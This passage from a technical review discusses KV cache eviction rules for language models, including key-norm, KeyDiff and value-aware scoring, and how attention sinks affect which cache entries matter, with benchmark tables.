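On average, K-norm did no better than Streaming-LLM, which chooses entries by position alone, but the two rules succeed on different tasks. K-norm scored 55.9 with a single needle, against 15.7 for Streaming-LLM, so key norms carry some information about which tokens in the middle of a text are worth keeping. With decoys in the prompt, K-norm fell to 8.7. The decoys have the same form as the needle, and their norms are fixed before the question arrives, so the rule has little basis for keeping the right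 one. Q-Filters has the same limitation and scored only 22.9 with decoys. Q-Filters beat K-norm by the most in tracing variables and counting common words, where the model needs many entries from across the prompt.

Q-Filters also did better in the needle test on Llama-3.1-8B, where it averaged 91% with more than 98% of the cache removed. Its advantage was less clear on Qwen-2.5, and early attempts with OLMo-2 failed. Godey and colleagues attribute this to differences in how those models compute queries and keys.

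### A direction fitted to attention

The average query is only one candidate for the direction that matters. Shijo and Yoshihama (2026), in *A Shared Future-Attention Direction in Key Space for KV Cache Eviction*, searched instead for the direction that best predicts the attention tokens actually receive later. They start from an identity that holds for any single query. Taking logarithms of the attention weights and subtracting their average gives

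log aᵢ − average of log a = (kᵢ − k̄)·q / √d

where k̄ is the average key. The softmax denominator cancels because it is the same for every token. For one query, then, a key's length and angle affect its rank only through their combined effect on the projection. With many queries the relation is no longer exact, since each has its own denominator, but it stays close to a straight line if the queries don't vary too much in the directions that separate the keys.

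Shijo and Yoshihama took 192 ordinary documents, usually treated the first 4,096 tokens as the cache, and measured the attention those tokens received from the next 128 tokens. They then fitted one direction per document in each key head. Rotary position encoding initially made these directions transfer poorly between texts of different lengths. After they rotated each direction back to a common starting position, a single component explained 86% of the variance among the directions in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct.

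The shared direction's ranking of tokens correlated with the attention those tokens went on to receive in LongBench texts that weren't used for fitting. The average rank correlation for each of two Llama and two Qwen3 models was between 0.69 and 0.73. The fit excluded the first four tokens, so the usual attention sinks at the start of a text don't account for this. The correlation varied widely between tasks, though. In one head of Qwen3-1.7B, it was 0.87 on meeting summaries but only 0.06 on trivia questions.

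The fitted direction also beat the one from Q-Filters when Shijo and Yoshihama used both in the same way, with the same calibration texts and the same four protected tokens. With 70% of the cache removed, the fitted direction scored 41.97 on LongBench with Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 37.94 for the Q-Filters direction, and 46.06 with Qwen3-8B, compared with 37.62. Removing the rotation correction lowered their full method's score by only 0.6 points on Qwen3-8B, so most of the advantage there probably came from fitting to attention itself. These results support the claim that a single direction per head ranks tokens well, but they also show that the average query only approximates that direction.

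### Keys that point away from the average key

In *KEYDIFF*, Park, Jones and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion without using queries. Their rule averages the keys in a head's cache, measures the cosine between each key and that average, and keeps the keys with the lowest cosines. Because a cosine doesn't depend on length, doubling or halving any one key wouldn't change which keys the rule keeps, as long as the average key stayed the same.

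One study compared each key's similarity to the other keys with the attention it received, using Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and prompts from a LongBench question-answering dataset. The less similar a key was to the rest, the more attention it got. The rank correlation averaged 0.94 over the 24 layers listed, and ranged from 0.90 to 0.97. Shijo and Yoshihama report lower figures, but they measured attention from the tokens that follow the cached text, on other tasks and models, so the gap doesn't show that their direction is a worse guide.

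Park and colleagues explain the correlation by how the keys and queries are arranged. Most keys lie close to the average key, and most queries lie close to the average query. The two averages point in opposing directions in every head they examined, so an ordinary key gets a low logit from nearly every query. A key that points away from the average key is likely to point more toward the queries. They found that the key furthest in angle from the average key in each head aligned with the average query.

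They also proved two results in support, but these add less than the measurements. One sets a minimum for the cosine between a query and a key that receives a given share of its attention. For a query of length 1 and keys up to length 15, a key that receives half the attention must have a cosine of at least −0.998. No cosine can be lower than −1, so the result rules out almost nothing. The other is more useful. It states that if the average key has a cosine α < 0 with the query, and some key has a cosine β > 0 with it, the cosine between that key and the average key is at most

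1 − (α − β)² / 2

With α = −0.6 and β = 0.6, the limit is 0.28, so the key would stand out clearly from keys nearly parallel to their average. But this assumes that the important key points toward the query, which Park and colleagues could establish only by measurement.

They then compared their rule with low-norm retention on LongBench. To imitate a device with little memory, they fed each prompt to the model in blocks of 128 tokens and evicted entries after every block, so the cache never stayed above its limit. Errors can build up because each eviction affects how the model processes the next block.

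| Model | Cache limit | Average share removed | Low-norm retention | KeyDiff | Full cache |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2,048 | 69% | 27.52 | 45.06 | 49.74 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | 47% | 40.14 | 48.14 | 49.74 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6,144 | 33% | 45.17 | 49.19 | 49.74 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8,192 | 23% | 47.61 | 49.55 | 49.74 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2,048 | 69% | 22.22 | 35.09 | 42.71 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4,096 | 47% | 30.13 | 40.28 | 42.71 |
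| Llama-3.2-3B | 6,144 | 33% | 35.60 | 41.88 | 42.71 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 8,192 | 23% | 38.89 | 42.40 | 42.71 |

KeyDiff, which uses only a key's angle, did better at every cache limit than low-norm retention, which uses only its length. KeyDiff's advantage grew as the cache shrank, and it was greatest on an English task that involves identifying which passage a summary describes. With a limit of 2,048 entries, Llama-3.1-8B scored 96.0 on that task under KeyDiff and 17.75 under low-norm retention.

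Park and colleagues also tried scoring keys by their dot product with the average key instead of the cosine, which brings length back into the score. Among keys that point roughly the same way as the average, this favors short ones. The change lowered the score of Llama-3.2-3B from 35.09 to 30.14 at the smallest limit and made almost no difference at the largest. They conclude that both direction and magnitude matter, but the cosine ignores magnitude and did better, which suggests that including magnitude does not help.

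This result seems to conflict with the theorem behind Q-Filters, which implies multiplying a key's cosine by its length. A likely reason is that the average key doesn't point exactly opposite to the average query, as Chen and colleagues' measurements of Llama 3.1 8B showed. Multiplying by length would then amplify a small error in the angle.

In Qwen3 8B, Chen and colleagues found the average key and average query nearly at right angles, so whether a key points away from the average key barely predicts whether it points toward the queries. KeyDiff should then do worse, and Shijo and Yoshihama found that its LongBench scores dropped sharply on the Qwen3 models they tested. With 70% of the cache removed from Qwen3-8B, KeyDiff scored 26.04% on a harder multiple-choice version of LongBench, compared with 33.40% for the full cache and 25% for guessing among the four answers.

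### Other accounts of the same results

KeyDiff may also work for a reason unrelated to where the queries point. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking KV Cache Eviction via a Unified Information-Theoretic Objective*, argue that it keeps a varied set of keys instead of near-duplicates, so the cache can respond to many possible queries. In a simplified model of attention without the softmax, they show that keeping varied keys roughly maximizes log det(I + KKᵀ), where the rows of K are the keys kept. Park and colleagues had likewise found that the keys their rule kept spanned a larger volume than those kept by two other rules.

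Variety could well partly explain KeyDiff, but it can't explain why short keys attract attention. For a single key, the quantity reduces to log(1 + |k|²), which is larger for long keys than for short ones. It also doesn't depend on the average query, and Yang and colleagues' own rule has a separate term that favors keys aligned with past queries.

Not all results favor dropping length. *ManifoldKV* (Datta, Neeraj and colleagues, 2026) scores each key by its straight-line distance from the average key, which depends on both angle and length. On a needle task with three keys and half the cache removed, this rule scored 92.4%, compared with 77.0% for KeyDiff. It did much worse than KeyDiff on texts of 64,000 tokens until the researchers replaced the single average with averages over shorter windows. Park and colleagues had also tried a Euclidean variant of their rule, which did far worse than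 the cosine version, so the benefit seems to depend on the details. A key can also be far from the average because it is either unusually long or unusually short. ManifoldKV's success therefore suggests that an unusual length can be informative, but not that short keys are the important ones.

### How much of the effect belongs to length

Park and colleagues play down length partly because they found that most keys have similar norms. *Sparse Attention as a Range Searching Problem*, however, reports key norms from 0.37 to 923 in its run of Qwen2.5-7B. The average norm varied 17-fold between layers and 2.5-fold between heads, but only 1.4-fold between token positions. An eviction rule compares tokens within one head, so most of this range is irrelevant to it. The position figure averages over all heads, though, so it could hide larger differences within some of them.

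A sink token with a short key can get high attention without that key pointing closely along the queries, so Park and colleagues go too far in claiming that it must point as nearly as possible along them. Shortening a key whose logit is negative raises the logit toward zero, even if the key's angle to the query stays the same. Suppose 1,000 other keys all have logits of −4. A key of almost no length then gets about 5% of the attention, and to get half it would need a logit of 2.9, which requires a positive cosine. But if the other logits are −8, the same tiny key gets 75%. Logits that low are plausible in heads where queries and keys point in opposing directions. With d = 128, a query and a key of length 15 at a cosine of −0.6 have a logit of about −12.

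Being short can therefore help a key receive high attention, but only where the angle between queries and keys makes logits negative, and it can never raise a logit above zero. In the Llama models tested, a key's length is a rough substitute for its projection on the direction of the queries, and selecting entries by direction works better than selecting them by length. Together, the results from Q-Filters and KeyDiff imply that length is not an independent cause of attention.

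This also makes sense of the test in which Devoto and colleagues set the largest entries of short keys to zero. For example, the key (3, −1) has length 3.16 and a projection of 3 onto a query that points along the first axis. Setting the key's first entry to zero shortens it to length 1, but also reduces the projection, and therefore the logit, to 0. Removing a few large entries can thus make a token lose attention even though its key gets shorter, if those entries aligned the key with the queries.

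The norm swap by Tao and colleagues changed the length of keys while holding their direction fixed, and it made prediction worse, but only in small models. Neither Godey and colleagues nor Park and colleagues made this kind of change. A sharper test for a large model would be to rescale all the keys in a head to the same length and measure how much of the original ranking of tokens by attention remains. If most of it remained, the short keys in that head would be getting attention mainly because of their direction.

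## Attention sinks and how much of the effect they explain

The tokens with short keys and high attention in the 2024 plots included two typical attention sinks, the opening marker and the full stop. If sinks account for most of the link between key norm and attention, a short key may be weak evidence that a model uses a token's content. Sinks also complicate the removal experiment, because a rule that evicts the shortest keys evicts the sinks first.

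### How researchers found sinks

Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, wanted models to process endless text with a cache of fixed size. Keeping only the most recent tokens failed. Perplexity exploded as soon as the opening tokens of the text left the cache, although they were far back and usually had nothing to do with the next word. For Llama-2-13B, reading a book of 65,000 tokens, the results were:

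| Entries in the cache | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| 1,024 most recent tokens | 5,158 |
| First 4 tokens and 1,020 most recent | 5.40 |
| 4 line breaks in place of the first 4 tokens, and 1,020 most recent | 5.60 |

Line breaks worked nearly as well as the original words they replaced, so the model needed some token at the start of the text, regardless of its content. The effect of removing the opening tokens varied between models. Perplexity rose from 12.12 to 17.90 in Falcon-7B and from 9.59 to 3,360 in Llama-2-7B.

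Xiao and colleagues trace sinks to the softmax, which makes a head's attention weights sum to one. The head therefore has to put weight somewhere even when no earlier token is relevant. The first tokens are suited to receive it because every later token can attend to them. In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024), Gu, Pang and colleagues tested this idea by training a one-billion-parameter model whose attention weights didn't have to sum to one. Only about 2% of its heads had a sink on the first token, compared with 45% in an ordinary model of the same size, and its prediction loss was slightly higher (3.10 against 3.07).

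Gu and colleagues count a head as having a sink if the first token receives more than 30% of the attention on average. In short texts, this was true of 92% of heads in Llama-2-7B and 99% in Llama-3-8B. The figures were still 90% and 91% for strings of random tokens. *Attention Sink in Transformers*, a survey of more than 200 studies by Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026), defines sinks by the mismatch between the attention they receive and the little they contribute to meaning. A passkey is therefore not a sink, even if it gets 80% of a head's attention when someone asks for it.

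The tokens that become sinks differ between models. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that Llama-2-13B uses only the first token, while Llama-2-7B also uses the first full stop or line break. Mistral-7B and Llama-2-70B also use other punctuation and words with little meaning, such as "of" and "and". However, *House of Cards* (2024) found that Mistral-7B uses the first full stop instead of an ordinary word in first position, unless the text begins with the special opening marker.

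### Why a huge hidden state gives a short key

A sink token's hidden state, the vector that each layer updates, is very large. In Llama-2-7B, Sun, Chen and colleagues measured a largest entry of about 2,600, compared with a median of 0.2. The extreme values appear in the same two of the vector's 4,096 positions in every text. The first token in Llama-3-8B has a similarly large hidden state, but Gu and colleagues found that its keys and values have much smaller norms than those of other tokens.

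*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how this happens. The first token can attend only to itself, so early attention layers transform it in the same way in every text, which pushes its hidden state toward one direction. In an early layer (the second one in Llama-2-7B), the feed-forward block, which processes each token separately, strongly amplifies anything that points in this direction and writes huge values into a few entries of the hidden state. Later layers only add to the hidden state, so the values persist until a block near the end of the model cancels them. In each of seven Llama and Qwen models, more than 98% of the tokens in the vocabulary produced these values when placed first. Full stops and line breaks can trigger the same process because they attend mostly to themselves in early layers.

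An intervention in *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) supports this explanation. They blocked the token at index 10 in Llama-2-7B from attending to anything before it, and it became a sink. They argue that most tokens receive an average of many value vectors, which evens out the differences between them, while a token that attends only to itself keeps the extremes of its own value vector. Amplifying how far one token's attention output deviated from the average also created a sink, but only making that output longer did not.

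Before each attention step, the model normalises the hidden state h, which has D entries, by rescaling it to a standard length:

h̃ = √D × h / |h|

Suppose that D is 4 and that two sinks and an ordinary token have these hidden states:

| Token | Hidden state | After normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Sink A | (2000, −1500, 3, 1) | (1.60, −1.20, 0.00, 0.00) |
| Sink B | (2080, −1560, −2, 5) | (1.60, −1.20, 0.00, 0.00) |
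| Ordinary token | (3, 1, −2, 2) | (1.41, 0.47, −0.94, 0.94) |

All three normalised vectors have length 2. Normalisation removes the huge norm before the model computes the key, so the norm can't make the key longer. It also makes the two sinks practically identical, because their extreme entries are far larger than the entries that distinguished them. Multiplying this nearly constant vector by the head's key matrix gives a nearly constant key, which the head can learn to treat as a default target.

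This explains how a huge hidden state can produce a short key, but not why it does, since the matrix could just as well have stretched that direction. It also helps explain why Devoto and colleagues saw a few peaked entries at the same positions in the short keys of different texts. A sink's key depends on only a few entries of the hidden state, and these hardly vary from one text to another.

Sinks also fit the conclusion that direction matters more than length. Gu and colleagues found that the product of the query and key lengths is comparatively small for the first token, but the cosine between them is large enough to make up for it. Sun, Chen and colleagues found that in Llama-2-7B, logits between ordinary tokens tend to be negative, while those for sinks are slightly positive. A short key reduces the attention a sink gets, because it makes that positive logit smaller.

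Attention sinks usually arise from huge hidden states, but they can also arise in other ways. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models with different kinds of normalisation. Adding a second normalisation after each block reduced the largest hidden-state values from 3,818 to 520, but the share of heads with sinks hardly changed, from 46.0% to 44.7%.

### Tokens that become sinks partway through a model

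Sinks like these arise in the early layers and last through most of the model. Wong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks*, found others that appear only in the middle layers. They recorded the norms of hidden states, keys and values in every layer while models processed long solutions to competition math problems.

In Llama-2-7B-Chat, the first and eleventh tokens had huge hidden states and much shorter keys and values than other tokens throughout nearly the whole model. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a reasoning model, had similar sinks at the start of the text and others at positions 1,120, 2,768 and 9,530. These later tokens had ordinary norms until layer 22, where the feed-forward block turned their hidden states toward the direction of the opening sink. Their hidden-state norms then rose sharply, their key and value norms fell below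 those of ordinary tokens, and the tokens began to draw substantial attention.

This evidence is useful because it compares a token with itself. A link between short keys and attention across different tokens might only reflect which words have short keys. Here the word and its position stay the same, and its key becomes short relative to the other keys in the same layer just as the token becomes a sink. But the key's direction changes at the same time, so the comparison can't separate the effect of length from that of direction.

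These secondary sinks are mostly spaces, line breaks, digits and punctuation. They last for between 2 and 22 layers and draw less attention than the opening token. They appear where the opening sink is at its weakest, which suggests to Wong and colleagues that they compensate for it. To count sinks, the researchers looked for hidden states with a cosine above 0.95 to that of the first token. In 30 texts, the averages were:

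| Model | Early sinks per text | Secondary sinks per text |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 2 | 2.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1 | 4.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 1 | 1,124 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 1 | 3,195 |

An eviction rule that always keeps the first few tokens therefore protects every sink in Llama-3.1-8B, at least by this measure, but almost none in Qwen3-32B. A token can also be ordinary in one layer and a sink in the next, so protecting sinks properly would require a separate list of them for each layer.

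### What removing a sink does

Suppose a head gives 80% of its attention to a sink, 15% to token A and 5% to token B. Evicting the sink leaves A and B with a combined weight of 0.20. The softmax rescales their weights to sum to one, so it multiplies each by 1 / 0.20 = 5. In general, if the sink held a share s, every remaining weight grows by a factor of

1 / (1 − s)

To see what happens to the output, let each value be a single number: 0 for the sink, 10 for A and −2 for B.

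| | Weight of sink | Weight of A | Weight of B | Head output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before eviction | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 1.4 |
| After eviction | none | 0.75 | 0.25 | 7.0 |

The output is five times as large, even though A still has three times the weight of B and the sink's value of zero contributed nothing. If the sink had held 95% of the weight, the output would be 20 times as large. This happens in many heads and layers at once, and the later layers were never trained on such outputs.

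The first token can be used to test whether a model relies on a token that carries no information about the text. It attends only to itself, so its stored key and value don't depend on what follows. If every text starts with the same marker, the marker's cache entry is always the same and carries no information about any particular text. Xiao and colleagues trained a 160-million-parameter model with such a marker. Its perplexity was 18.01 when the cache held the marker and the 1,023 most recent tokens. When they removed the marker and kept the 1,024 most recent tokens, perplexity rose to 1,235.

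Sun, Chen and colleagues showed much the same in Llama-2-7B without evicting anything. In the layer where extreme values first appear in the hidden states, they set four of them to zero. Perplexity became too large to compute, and average accuracy on five question-answering and reasoning tests fell from 69% to 37%. Setting the same four values to their average over other texts made almost no difference. The model therefore depends on these values but doesn't use them to store anything about the particular text.

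Gu and colleagues trained small models of about 60 million parameters with an attention sink that isn't a token. They added one learned key to each head and fixed its value vector at zero, so the key could absorb attention without adding anything to the output.

| Model | Heads with a sink on the extra key | Heads with a sink on the first token | Prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | none available | 18.2% | 3.73 |
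| Extra key, value fixed at zero | 73.3% | 0.0% | 3.72 |
| Extra value only | none available | 17.5% | 3.73 |

With the extra key available, the first token stopped being a sink, and the model predicted text as well as before. In further runs, Gu and colleagues fixed the extra value vector to be nonzero. The larger they made it, the less attention the extra key received, until the sink moved back to the first token. So in these models, a sink works best when attention to it has no effect on the output.

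An attention head can reduce its contribution by giving more weight to the sink when no other token is useful. Sun, Canziani and colleagues built this control into the model directly, as a gate that scales each head's output depending on the current token. The share of heads with sinks fell from 46.0% to 6.4%, with no change in perplexity. Models with such gates may not need sinks, but in models without gates, evicting the sink removes this way of reducing a head's contribution.

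In *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs*, Yoo, Jang and Chung (2026) studied two models that process video, sound and text together. The sinks in one of them, Qwen2.5-Omni, had short keys with a few relatively large entries. The researchers left the sinks in place but shortened their keys further by setting only the largest entry to zero, and most of the attention to the sinks disappeared.

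| Entries of each sink key set to zero | Qwen2.5-Omni, AVUT | Qwen2.5-Omni, DailyOmni | SALMONN2+, AVUT | SALMONN2+, DailyOmni |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.8% | 54.1% | 56.7% | 51.7% |
| Largest | 61.3% | 48.6% | 51.1% | 37.8% |
| Ten largest | 58.9% | 45.5% | 37.8% | 25.9% |

AVUT and DailyOmni are sets of questions about videos. Every token's value was still in the cache, so accuracy fell because attention had moved. The drop was moderate, particularly in Qwen2.5-Omni, and much less severe than Llama-2's collapse when it loses its opening tokens. This may be because the sinks still received some attention, but it may also be that not every model fails completely without its sinks.

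### Lost sinks or lost information?

The near-zero retrieval scores under high-norm retention could mean that the evicted entries held information the model needed. But the rule also evicts the sinks from nearly every head where they operate, which could explain the low scores too. Devoto and colleagues describe no exemption for the opening marker or any other token. They note that short keys with a few peaks resemble sinks, but they didn't run a control for the effect of losing the sinks.

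In the retrieval tests, losing the sinks could well be enough to explain the result, because both models derive from Llama-2-7B, whose perplexity rises into the thousands when only its opening tokens are missing. A model in that state can't write out a passkey even if the number is still in its cache. The near-zero scores are therefore very weak evidence that the other short-key entries held anything important.

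Random removal has a milder form of the same problem, because when half the entries are removed, about half the heads lose any given sink. Some of the advantage of keeping low-norm entries over random removal must therefore come from reliably keeping the sinks, but the 2024 results don't show how much.

Keeping the sinks in the cache under all three rules would settle the question. If high-norm retention then did about as well as random removal, the loss of sinks would explain its collapse. If it still did much worse, the other tokens with short keys must matter too. No one appears to have published this experiment. Liu and colleagues kept the first four tokens under every rule they compared but didn't test high-norm retention.

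### What sinks leave unexplained

Some of the correlation between key norm and attention clearly comes from sinks. In Llama-2-7B, the extreme hidden states first appear in the output of the second layer, so attention concentrates on sinks only from the third layer on. Xiao and colleagues' attention maps show that the first two layers mostly attend to nearby tokens. Devoto and colleagues kept the full cache in these two layers because key norm was a poor guide to attention there. Key norm therefore begins to predict attention at about the depth where sinks begin to operate.

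But sinks can't fully explain the link. It was also weak in some layers around the twelfth, where sinks are well established. Liu and colleagues still found a strong link in several heads of Llama-3-8B after leaving out the first token, which is the main sink in that model family.

The passkey result is harder still to explain by sinks alone, because there are so few of them. With 90% of a 30,000-token cache removed, each head keeps 3,000 entries, of which about two are sinks if the long-text version of Llama-2-7B has the same sinks as the original. Those sinks keep the model working, but they can't supply a five-digit number. Streaming-LLM, which also keeps the main sinks, rarely found even a single needle in Godey and colleagues' test. Low-norm retention must therefore have kept some information about the passkey itself.

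It is less certain that the method kept the passkey because the passkey tokens had short keys. Keeping a random tenth of the entries would still preserve any given token in about one head in ten, and the prompt contains the passkey twice. If the sinks had been protected, random removal might have done much better on this easy test than it did in 2024.

The best evidence on this point comes from *ValueDiff* (Park, Choi and Lee, 2026), which tested several eviction rules on RULER prompts of about 8,000 tokens. Every rule kept the first token and the 128 most recent ones, and evicted entries block by block, as in the original KeyDiff tests. The table gives accuracy as a percentage of the model's accuracy with its full cache.

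| Rule | Llama 3.1-8B, 2,000 entries | Llama 3.1-8B, 4,000 entries | Llama 3.2-3B, 2,000 entries | Llama 3.2-3B, 4,000 entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token and recent tokens only | 40.1 | 60.4 | 40.2 | 60.6 |
| SnapKV (attention) | 75.5 | 85.0 | 72.2 | 82.3 |
| KeyDiff (key direction) | 89.6 | 95.2 | 92.9 | 97.4 |
| Low-norm retention | 91.8 | 95.5 | 79.6 | 94.1 |

With 2,000 entries, low-norm retention preserved 91.8% of Llama 3.1-8B's accuracy, while a cache of the same size that held only the first token and recent text preserved 40.1%. Both caches contained the first token, the only sink that Wong and colleagues detected in this model, so the gap of more than 50 points must come from other tokens. Low-norm retention also beat SnapKV.

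A cache of recent tokens is a weak baseline for this comparison because it discards the whole middle of the prompt, where many of the answers are. Park, Choi and Lee didn't include a rule that keeps the first token and chooses the rest at random, or one that keeps the first token and then the keys with the largest norms. Their results make it very likely that low-norm retention preserves both sinks and useful content in Llama models, but they don't show how much of that success is due to the norm.

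## Value norms and the size of a token's contribution

Low-norm retention chooses entries by their keys alone and ignores their values. Since a head's output is the sum of all the vectors aᵢvᵢ, the contribution of token i has length

|aᵢvᵢ| = aᵢ|vᵢ|

A token with 50% of the attention and a value vector of length 1 contributes as much as a token with 5% of the attention and a value vector of length 10.

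Suppose a head has three tokens in its cache and |q|/√d is 1, so each logit is the key's norm times its cosine with the query. Each value is a single number to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Token | Key norm | Cosine | Logit | Attention weight | Value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.090 | 4 | 0.36 |
| B | 4 | 0.75 | 3 | 0.665 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| C | 5 | 0.4 | 2 | 0.245 | 6 | 1.47 |

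A has the shortest key, B gets the most attention, and C makes the largest contribution, about two-thirds of the head's output of 2.16. If the cache had room for only one entry, low-norm retention would keep A, a rule based on attention would keep B, and one based on contribution would keep C.

### Contributions in BERT

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, measured contributions in BERT at a time when most studies of attention looked only at the weights. They also took account of the output projection W_O, a matrix that turns a head's output into an update to the hidden state. Because this step is linear, one can apply it to each value before adding them up:

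oW_O = Σᵢ aᵢ(vᵢW_O)

They then measured aᵢ|vᵢW_O| for every token in 992 Wikipedia extracts of up to 128 tokens, in all 144 of the model's heads. The lengths of the projected values typically varied by about 22% around a head's average. In the head with the widest spread, they ranged from 0.96 to 12.66.

BERT places a special marker at the start of its input and a separator after each passage. These markers, along with commas and periods, get very large attention weights, which had made them look important. Kobayashi and colleagues found that they generally contribute little, because their projected value vectors tend to be short where their attention weights are high. The rank correlation between attention weight and vector length was −0.69 for separators, −0.34 for the opening marker and −0.25 for commas and periods. For all other tokens it was −0.06, so the two were almost unrelated.

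This supported an earlier guess that a BERT head attends to the separator when it has nothing useful to collect. Common words also had shorter projected values than rare ones. A word's rarity had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the length of its projected value, but only 0.06 with its attention weight. In a German-to-English translation model, contributions matched source words to their translations more accurately than attention weights did. But Kobayashi and colleagues removed nothing from either model, so they didn't test whether tokens with small contributions are dispensable.

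### Value-Aware Token Pruning

Guo, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2024), in *Attention Score is not All You Need for Token Importance Indicator*, turned the idea into an eviction rule, Value-Aware Token Pruning. It multiplies a token's attention score S by the L1 norm of its value:

Iᵢ = Sᵢ × |vᵢ|₁

S is the token's accumulated attention, either in full, as in H2O, or only from the last 400 tokens, as in Scissorhands. Guo and colleagues ran both rules with and without the value norm on the 16 English tasks of LongBench, removing half the cache. With LLaMA2-7B-chat, adding the value norm beat H2O on 12 tasks and Scissorhands on 13. With Vicuna-v1.5-7B, a Llama-2 model tuned for longer texts, it won on 12 and 14. The average scores over all 16 tasks show how large the gains were:

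| Rule | LLaMA2-7B-chat | Vicuna-v1.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Full cache | 32.7 | 31.8 |
| H2O | 31.8 | 30.5 |
| H2O with value norm | 32.2 | 31.5 |
| Scissorhands | 31.7 | 29.7 |
| Scissorhands with value norm | 32.4 | 31.3 |

Eviction had lowered results by only one or two points, so the new score's gains of 0.4 to 1.6 points recovered between about half and four-fifths of the loss. The choice of norm mattered little. On four question-answering tasks, results averaged 28.0 with the L1 norm and 27.7 with the L2 norm.

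Some of the improvement may come from protecting the start of the prompt rather than from using value norms. The new rule always kept the first 20 tokens of the prompt in LLaMA2-7B-chat and the first 40 in Vicuna, while the H2O and Scissorhands baselines could discard them. Those tokens can include part of the task's instructions. Guo and colleagues don't report a run that protects the same tokens but ranks the rest by attention alone, which would have isolated the effect of the value norm.

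### Why the first tokens needed an exemption

Guo and colleagues protected these tokens because their scoring rule undervalues attention sinks. In most heads from the fourth layer on, LLaMA2-7B-chat had two sinks with massive attention and values close to zero. Multiplying by the value norm lowers the sinks' scores, so the rule might evict entries the model needs.

The underlying problem is that contribution measures the wrong intervention. If one sets a token's value to zero but leaves its key in the cache, the head's output changes by exactly aᵢ|vᵢ|. Eviction removes the key as well, and the change is then the one that Bilal and colleagues derived, aᵢ/(1 − aᵢ) × |vᵢ − o|. For a token whose value is zero, this simplifies to

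aᵢ|ō|

where ō is the head's output after the eviction. This can be large even though the token contributes nothing.

In the three-token example, B plays the part of the sink. It makes the smallest contribution, but evicting it changes the output the most:

| Token | Change if its value is set to zero | Change if the entry is evicted |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| B | 0.33 | 3.30 |
| C | 1.47 | 1.24 |

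*Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) tests the milder intervention by setting the first token's value to zero after prefill and keeping its key, either in all heads or only in heads that gave this token more than 75% of their attention. The researchers conclude that in heads with such strong sinks, the value carries no useful information and the token mainly absorbs surplus attention. A model can therefore rely on a token's key even when it doesn't need the token's value.

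*CAOTE* (Goel, Park and colleagues, 2025) scores tokens with the full eviction formula, so a sink's score reflects the attention it receives. The paper adds this score to H2O, SnapKV and TOVA (a rule that ranks tokens by the latest query's attention). In tests on Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models that evicted entries after every 128 tokens of the prompt, it improved all three rules on LongBench, and H2O by more than 30%. The formula is exact only for evicting one token and only for the current query, so it can still give a low score to an entry needed for a later question.

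Guo and colleagues don't report results for Value-Aware Token Pruning without the exemption for sinks, so it is unclear how often the method would have evicted them. Suppose a sink gets half of a head's attention and has a value vector one-twentieth the usual length, while 4,000 other tokens with values of the usual length share the remaining attention equally. The sink scores 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025 and each other token scores 0.000125, so the sink still ranks first by a factor of 200. It would be at risk only if its value were far shorter or the head gave it little attention. The exemption therefore shows a flaw in using contribution to measure need, but in many heads the flaw may not change which entries a rule keeps.

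### How short the values of sinks are

Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention*, compared the length of the first token's value vector with the median length in the same head for Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.2-1B, Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B. The typical ratio for each model was between 0.05 and 0.30, so the sink's value vector was roughly 3 to 20 times shorter than the median. The finding from BERT therefore extends to models that generate text.

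The value vectors of sinks also pointed slightly away from those of other tokens, with a cosine typically between −0.1 and −0.2. The value vectors of ordinary tokens, by contrast, were nearly at right angles to one another in the Llama and Mistral models and somewhat aligned in Gemma. Mudarisov and colleagues infer that a sink slightly subtracts from what the other tokens contribute, rather than being inactive.

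A token with a short value vector can also contribute a lot if it receives enough attention. Mudarisov and colleagues found that the sink had the largest aᵢ|vᵢ| more often than any other token in about 51% of heads in Gemma-7B and 60% in Llama-3.2-1B. In about 70% of heads in Llama-2-7B, neither the sink nor the current token ranked first most often. Sinks therefore commonly make small contributions, but not always. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise notes that a sink with a large value can dominate a head's output at many positions.

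Even value vectors with very small norms may need to be stored accurately. Su and colleagues describe a study in which storing the cache at lower numerical precision introduced disproportionately large errors at the attention sinks, because their value vectors are so small.

For a sink token, a key with a small norm usually marks a cache entry that receives much attention but supplies little content.

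### Scores with and without the value norm

Akulov, Sana and colleagues (2025) found in *KVCompose* that value norms varied by a factor of up to about 100, so two tokens with equal attention could contribute very different amounts. They tried weighting attention by the norm of the value, or of the projected value, and tested both versions on a tenth of the questions in a RULER set with prompts of up to 4,096 tokens. Qwen models improved modestly in some configurations, but Llama-3.1-8B got clearly worse. Akulov and colleagues kept the score based on attention alone.

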